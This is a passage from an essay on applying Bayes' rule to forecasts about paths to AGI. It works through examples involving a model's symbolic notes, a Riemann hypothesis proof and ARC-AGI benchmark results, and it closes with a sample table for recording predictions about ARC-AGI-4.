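Almost any pathway can explain a result once it is known. While playing, Astra wrote compact notes in a kind of algebra that recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. Marcus called this "extraordinarily" vindicating, since he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world. But a supporter of scaling could say that a neural network had learned to write the symbols because they were useful, without anyone building them in. Both explanations fit, and neither side had said beforehand how likely such notes would be under each view.

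Marcus's prediction that Astra would struggle with open-ended tasks is more useful than the vindication, because it would count against him if it turned out wrong. Testing it would require a list of tasks and a pass mark.

Faisal reports a similar explanation from the organisers of ARC Prize, who thought that the Riemann proof drew on the same skills that ARC-AGI-3 requires, such as planning and exploration. If so, scores on the test should help predict which companies' models will solve the next open problems. Nobody seems to have made that prediction before the proof appeared, so it still needs testing.

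Even a precise forecast can be disputed if it doesn't specify the test settings. A March forecast that no model would pass 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the start of December would have been right on the standard harness, where the best score was Fable 5.2's 81.2%, but wrong by the official results table, which now lists scores obtained with the companies' own settings.

### When every listed pathway is wrong

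Bayes' rule divides belief only among the pathways on the list. The three in the example leave out one of the main technical routes, in which many models work together.

A result that was improbable under every pathway suggests that the list of pathways, or an assumption they all share, needs revision. Suppose that in 2025 a forecaster gave a 50% chance that current methods are enough for AGI, a 30% chance that a component is missing and a 20% chance that AGI needs a new paradigm. Under these pathways, she gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 a 5%, 3% and 1% chance, respectively. If the proof appeared by then, her probabilities for the pathways would become 69%, 25% and 6%. She would have more reason to think current methods are enough, but because she had given the proof only a 3.6% chance overall, she should also ask whether all three pathways assumed too slow a rate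 of progress.

She can allow for this by reserving some probability for "none of these". If she reserved 10%, reduced the others in proportion, and gave the proof a 20% chance under an unlisted pathway, the proof would raise "none of these" to 38%. The 20% is little more than a guess, because she can't draw definite predictions from an unlisted pathway. The calculation is most useful as a prompt to look for the missing pathway.

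### Recording predictions beforehand

The best protection against most of these problems is to write down what each pathway predicts before the result is known. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require forming new ideas instead of applying known ones. A record of predictions for that test might look like this, again with illustrative numbers.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
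| Question | Will any general-purpose model score at least 50% on the private tasks within a year of launch? |
| Conditions | The company's usual memory settings, no harness written for the test, and a cost of at most $50,000 |
| Cutoff for current methods | Methods in public use by December 2026 |
| Priors | 50% current methods, 30% one missing component, 20% new paradigm |
| Chance of success under each | 60%, 35%, 15% |
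| Probabilities after success | 69%, 24%, 7% |
| Probabilities after failure | 35%, 35%, 30% |
| Other explanation to check | Training on imitations: the score should hold up on new tasks in a different format |
| When to revise the list | If the result had an overall chance below 5% |
| Judge and date | A named person outside the companies, one year after launch |

Filling in both outcomes exposes some mistakes immediately. The overall chance of success here is 43.5%. Her average confidence in current methods after the result must equal her confidence now, and it does:

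0.435 × 69% + 0.565 × 35% ≈ 50%

If she finds that success would raise her confidence in current methods and failure would leave it unchanged, her numbers are inconsistent. If neither outcome would change her confidence much, the test may still be interesting, but it can't help her choose between the pathways.

Each pathway's supporters should assign its probabilities, because critics tend to attribute predictions to it that supporters would reject. Supporters of different pathways also need to agree on the conditions, as Marcus and Brundage did for the ten tasks in their bet. After several results, anyone can multiply the probabilities assigned to what happened under each pathway to see which pathway's predictions were best, though the comparison is fair only if the results are reasonably independent.
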